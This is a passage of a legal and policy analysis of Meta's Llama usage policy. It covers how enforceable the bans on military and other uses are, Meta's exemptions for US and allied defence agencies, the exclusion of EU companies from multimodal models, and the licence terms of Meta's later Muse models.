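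Precise wording would also help Meta. Henderson and Lemley think "highly specific terms furthest from copying" have the best chance of being enforced. The policy's references to the biological and chemical weapons statutes fit that description, but "military" and "harmful conduct" do not. The lawyer Kate Downing objects that use restrictions in AI licences are too vague, and *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023) finds a similar licence from BigScience unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it, so an army that used Llama only to schedule dental appointments would have a good defence.

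*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) argues for improving these licences rather than abandoning them. It argues that governments can't write rules as fast as AI changes, and that the right limits often depend on the model. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents, and such distinctions are hard to write into a general law. The paper finds important differences among 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, and proposes a tool that would let developers build licences from standard clauses. Standard clauses could also help in court, because a ruling on one developer's clause would guide the reading of the same clause in other licences.

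The argument for using licences draws on the long history of software licensing. But ordinary software is protected by copyright and model weights may not be, so that history is weaker evidence that a court would enforce a licence for weights.

### Do laws against hacking help?

Meta might also turn to laws against circumvention and hacking, especially if someone removes Llama's refusals. The DMCA forbids bypassing technical locks, but again only on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office said in 2024 that fine-tuning a model in ways that avoid its safeguards is not circumvention. Section 1202 of the DMCA protects copyright notices and licence terms attached to a work, but it could cover people who re-upload Llama without its licence only if the model is copyrighted. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to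 broaden that section in September 2026.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully access information don't violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars argue that removing a model's safeguards gives a user unauthorised access to abilities the developer had blocked. Henderson and Lemley call this argument a stretch, because the developer has handed over the whole model.

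### Three users, one forbidden product

Suppose a foreign army wants software that finds military vehicles in satellite photographs, and Meta has not given permission. Three users each build it from Llama 4: a US firm that clicked "I Accept", a programmer in Ohio who downloaded a re-uploaded copy that came without the licence, and the army's research institute.

Meta has its best case against the firm, which made a contract and broke its ban on military use. The firm could argue that federal copyright law preempts the contract claim, but Meta would reply that it objects to the purpose, not the copying. A copyright claim would be harder, because a court would probably treat the ban as a covenant (a contractual promise) rather than a condition of the copyright license.

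The remedy is less certain. Meta gave the model away, so it would struggle to show that the breach cost it money. It could end the licence and ask a court to order the firm to stop, but the judge would have some discretion to refuse. In practice, a letter from Meta might be enough to make the firm stop. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the licence as the first legal issue for many organisations considering an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley note that companies may obey terms to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win.

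The programmer's position depends almost entirely on copyright, because Meta has no contract to enforce against someone who never saw its terms. If the weights aren't protected by copyright, the programmer can ignore the policy. If they are, the programmer could be worse off than the firm, because someone who never accepted the licence may have no permission to copy Llama, and good faith is no defence to infringement. Meta could then seek damages and an order to stop, without showing that the policy forbids the product.

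If the institute used an unofficial copy, its legal position is much the same as the programmer's. If one of its researchers clicked "I Accept", Meta may have a contract, but it would still need a court with power over the institute. US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying abroad, and foreign states have broad immunity from lawsuits in US courts. Even if Meta won, it would probably have to ask the army's country to enforce the judgment. If that country were China, the Douyin ruling probably wouldn't help, because the institute doesn't compete with Meta for customers.

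Meta also has reasons not to sue. AI developers train models on data from other people's websites, so they benefit when courts refuse to enforce terms against data collection. But Meta also wants to keep data collectors off Facebook and Instagram. If it sued over Llama and lost on preemption, other companies could use the ruling against Meta's social media terms.

### Statutes instead of private terms

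Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to forbid harmful uses directly. A statute would bind both the firm and the programmer, whether or not they had accepted Meta's terms, and public officials could enforce it even if Meta chose not to act. Legislatures also answer to the public, whereas Meta writes its policy alone. Many of the worst uses, such as making child sexual abuse material, are already illegal in many places.

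Legislation has limits too. The First Amendment prevents US legislatures from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could forbid. New laws also take time, as McDuff and colleagues point out, and a US statute would do little to stop a foreign army.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, relies partly on licences. It requires AI providers to put hidden marks in generated content so that people can trace it. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add these marks. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley warn that licensees will have little incentive to comply if courts won't enforce the contract.

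Besides relying on contract, the Act itself requires licensees to stop using the system once the provider has revoked their licence. But that duty applies to a licensee who has disabled the hidden marks, so it would not cover the firm in the example, which broke only the ban on military use. Even if the programmer had removed the marks, it's unclear whether the duty would apply to someone who never accepted a licence that Meta could revoke.

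## Whom has Meta exempted or excluded, and what does that show?

Meta has lifted its ban on military work for governments and companies that it chose. On November 4, 2024, it opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) put the number of agencies and contractors at more than a dozen.

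Clegg named 14 companies as partners, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the data company Palantir, and Amazon and Microsoft, which host Llama for governments on secure servers. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was fine-tuning it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

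Clegg mentions America's "closest allies" in his post without listing them. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company would also share Llama with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, listed these additions, named new partners including Google Cloud and the chip maker AMD, and described a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command to speed up routine repairs. The same month, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, approved Llama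 for use by federal agencies. The approval made it easier for civilian agencies to adopt Llama too, but did not change what Meta permits.

The list leaves out many US allies. Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU, but Kaplan named only their institutions, so the Polish army is not clearly covered. Ukraine and Israel are missing too. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government", which gives Washington some influence over which armies may use the model.

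### Permission from outside the policy

Meta issued its Llama 4 policy in April 2025, five months after Clegg's announcement. The policy still bans military work and espionage, with no stated exception. A US Army officer who downloads Llama 4 therefore agrees to a ban on the kind of work Clegg had invited.

A contractor would be safest with a signed agreement with Meta that overrides the standard terms. Meta's partners may have such agreements, but neither Clegg nor Kaplan describes one. Anyone else can email Meta for permission. Meta decides these requests case by case, and its FAQ includes no criteria or deadline for an answer, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar requests alike.

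A contractor with neither an agreement nor an email would have to rely on the announcements. They would probably protect it if Meta sued, because US courts are reluctant to let a company invite people to do something and then sue them for doing it. But they are loosely worded. Clegg's covers "private sector partners supporting" the agencies' work, which clearly includes Lockheed Martin but may not include a small firm that supplies one of Lockheed's suppliers. Meta could also probably withdraw this permission for future work, which would worry a company that had built a product on it.

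### Does the exemption cover weapons?

Clegg and Kaplan do not say whether exempt users may put Llama into weapons or use it to choose targets. Most of the uses they describe are far from combat: repairs, logistics, computer code and tracking terrorists' money. Scale AI's work on adversaries' "vulnerabilities" comes closest. These could be flaws in computer networks or gaps in air defences, and a list of gaps in air defences could help a military choose targets.

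The policy bans "weapon development" separately from military work, so a contractor that wanted Llama to help design a missile would need Meta to lift both bans. Meta's announcements refer only to defence and "national security" uses in general. Lockheed Martin and Anduril make weapons, so Meta must have expected the question of weapon development to come up, but their presence on the list doesn't show whether Meta lifted that ban.

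The only limits in the announcements are general principles. Both posts say that countries must use AI "ethically, responsibly", and in line with international law. Both also cite the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of commitments that the United States and many of its allies have endorsed but that is not legally binding. Clegg and Kaplan place the responsibility on the countries and do not describe any role for Meta in checking. Unless the private agreements are stricter, an exempt army accepts fewer conditions on its use of Llama than a business without an exemption does.

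### Meta's reasons, and its interests

One of the two main reasons Clegg and Kaplan give is security. Meta wants the United States and its allies to have good tools, and Llama suits secret work because an army can download it, fine-tune it on classified data and run it without sending that data to an AI company.

The other reason is influence over technical standards. Clegg expects the world to settle on a standard for open models, as it did with Linux and with Android, Google's phone software. He wants that standard to be American rather than Chinese, and argues that wide adoption of American models will help.

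Meta also had a commercial interest in pleasing the government. Two people with knowledge of the company said in the Deccan Herald report that its executives feared harsh regulation of open-weight models by the United States and others. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, counted 13 uses of "open source" in the body of Clegg's post and read the post as an attempt to win acceptance for Meta's version of the term. After the news that Chinese military researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model to make ChatBIT, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul called for export controls to keep American AI away from China. Lawmakers would presumably be slower to restrict open-weight models if the US military depended on one.

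TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* suggests that the ChatBIT reports may have prompted the exemption. Meyer thinks this unlikely, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days. Meyer's argument is more convincing, particularly since some partners had already built things with Llama by the day of the announcement. The reports may still have affected how Meta presented the exemption.

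### A safety rule or a choice of customers?

One objection to the exemption is that it makes a safety rule depend on who the customer is. The policy bans military work under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, and the US military's work can cause both. Meyer observed that ChatBIT's makers had done roughly what Meta was now letting US contractors do, "only without its permission".

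If Meta banned military work because language models make mistakes, the exemption is hard to defend, since Llama is as likely to invent facts for a British analyst as for a Chinese one. Meta could reply that its partners have the expertise to test the model first, but it has not offered to exempt power companies on that ground, even those with government certification.

If the ban was meant to keep Llama from people who would use it badly, choosing customers serves that purpose, just as governments control arms exports by selling to allies and refusing others. But export controls usually come with published rules, a government that answers to voters, and officials who can seize a shipment, whereas Meta has a list in a blog post and no means of keeping the file from anyone.

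The other common objection is that the ban never stopped adversaries. Chinese military researchers used Llama 2 despite it. While the ban applied to everyone, it most restricted the armies and contractors most likely to obey it. This is a good argument for exempting allies, but it is equally an argument for dropping the ban.

The effort that Meta and its partners put into a public exemption also suggests that contractors took the ban seriously, since a company that ignores a rule doesn't need an exemption from it. That would make sense for a firm like Lockheed Martin, which depends on government contracts and employs lawyers to read licences.

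The exemption is weaker evidence that the ban had restrained defence firms than it first appears, because some were already using Llama. Clegg wrote that Lockheed Martin "has incorporated" Llama into its AI systems, and Oracle and Scale AI were already at work. These firms may have asked Meta for permission privately, which would mean they respected the ban. They may have judged that writing code or summarising maintenance manuals was not "military" use, or they may have started without worrying about the policy. A public announcement also advertises Meta and its partners, even if it permits nothing that firms weren't already doing. Figures on defence firms' use of Llama before and after November 2024 would help show whether the ban had restrained them, but Meta cannot collect those figures and the firms have little reason to publish them.

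### The European exclusion

Meta withheld some Llama models from European businesses while it was opening them to allied armies. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has denied rights in multimodal (image-and-text) models to individuals who live in the EU and to companies whose principal place of business is there. Both models that Meta released as Llama 4 in April 2025 are multimodal, so the policy excludes EU companies from all of Llama 4. They may still use text-only models such as Llama 3.3.

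In July 2024, before Llama 3.2 came out, Meta told the news site Axios that it would hold back its multimodal models because the regulatory environment in Europe was unpredictable. Axios reported that the dispute was about training AI on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law, not about the AI Act.

The exclusion has little effect on which products Europeans can use. The clause exempts "end users of a product or service" that contains a multimodal model, and Meta confirms in its FAQ that a company based outside the EU may sell such products there. That company may also use developers in its EU office to build them. So a Boston firm may have its Berlin staff build an app on Llama 4 and sell it to German customers, but a Berlin firm may not build the same app.

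The FAQ draws some fine distinctions for international groups:

| Who wants to use a multimodal Llama model | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A person living in the EU who works directly for a non-EU company | Yes for that company's work, no for personal projects |
| A non-EU company owned by or affiliated with an EU company | Yes, if no EU affiliate takes part in development or distribution |
| An EU customer of a non-EU company's product | Yes, as an end user |

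Under these answers, whether an engineer in Munich may work on Llama 4 can depend on which legal entity employs her, even if her code, desk and customers would be the same. She may if a US company employs her directly, but not if it employs her through a German subsidiary, as many US companies do, because the subsidiary is an EU-based affiliate.

This clause also works differently in law from the policy's list of forbidden uses. An EU company never receives a licence for the multimodal models, so a court would not need to decide whether it had broken a condition or a covenant. If copyright protects the weights, the company's copying would be infringement. Otherwise, Meta may have very little to enforce, because the clause withholds permission but contains no promise by the company not to use the models.

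The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2025 exemption, which covers France, Germany, Italy and the EU's own institutions. France's defence ministry is neither an individual nor a company, so the clause does not seem to exclude it. A French arms maker is a company, and Kaplan did not explain whether the exemption gives it the rights in Llama 4 that the policy withholds. Such a company would be wise to get a written answer from Meta.

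### Which terms cover Meta's newer models?

Since Llama 4, Meta has moved to a new family of models called Muse and has changed its terms from one model to the next. It released the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta returned to releasing downloadable weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that handles images and video. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0. This standard licence excludes no countries and bans no uses, so it would not stop an army or a power company from using Glimmer. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". A separate usage policy may also apply. Baseten, a company that hosts Meta's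 models, says on its *Meta AI* page that Glimmer's use is "subject to its terms and usage policy", but does not identify the policy.

Meta brought restrictions back for a much larger model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, whose weights it released on October 15, 2026, under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. It also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months, whereas Llama's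 licence set its threshold by number of users.

Meta may also have dropped the European exclusion. Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video, yet the Dutch company Nebius is among its hosts. This is only weak evidence, because Nebius is a large business and probably has its own agreement with Meta.

Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the EU's AI Act rewards opening weaker models while keeping stronger ones closed, because it exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer fits that exemption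 more easily than Muse Spark Open, whose banned uses make it doubtful that its licence counts as open source.

Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and, Kitson reports, regards adoption abroad as good. Meta is therefore still offering its weights to people in China while relying on the licence to keep the Chinese army from using them. Allied armies also face some uncertainty, because Clegg and Kaplan exempted them only for Llama. A defence ministry that wants to use Muse Spark Open would be wise to ask Meta for permission again, or it could settle for the smaller Glimmer.
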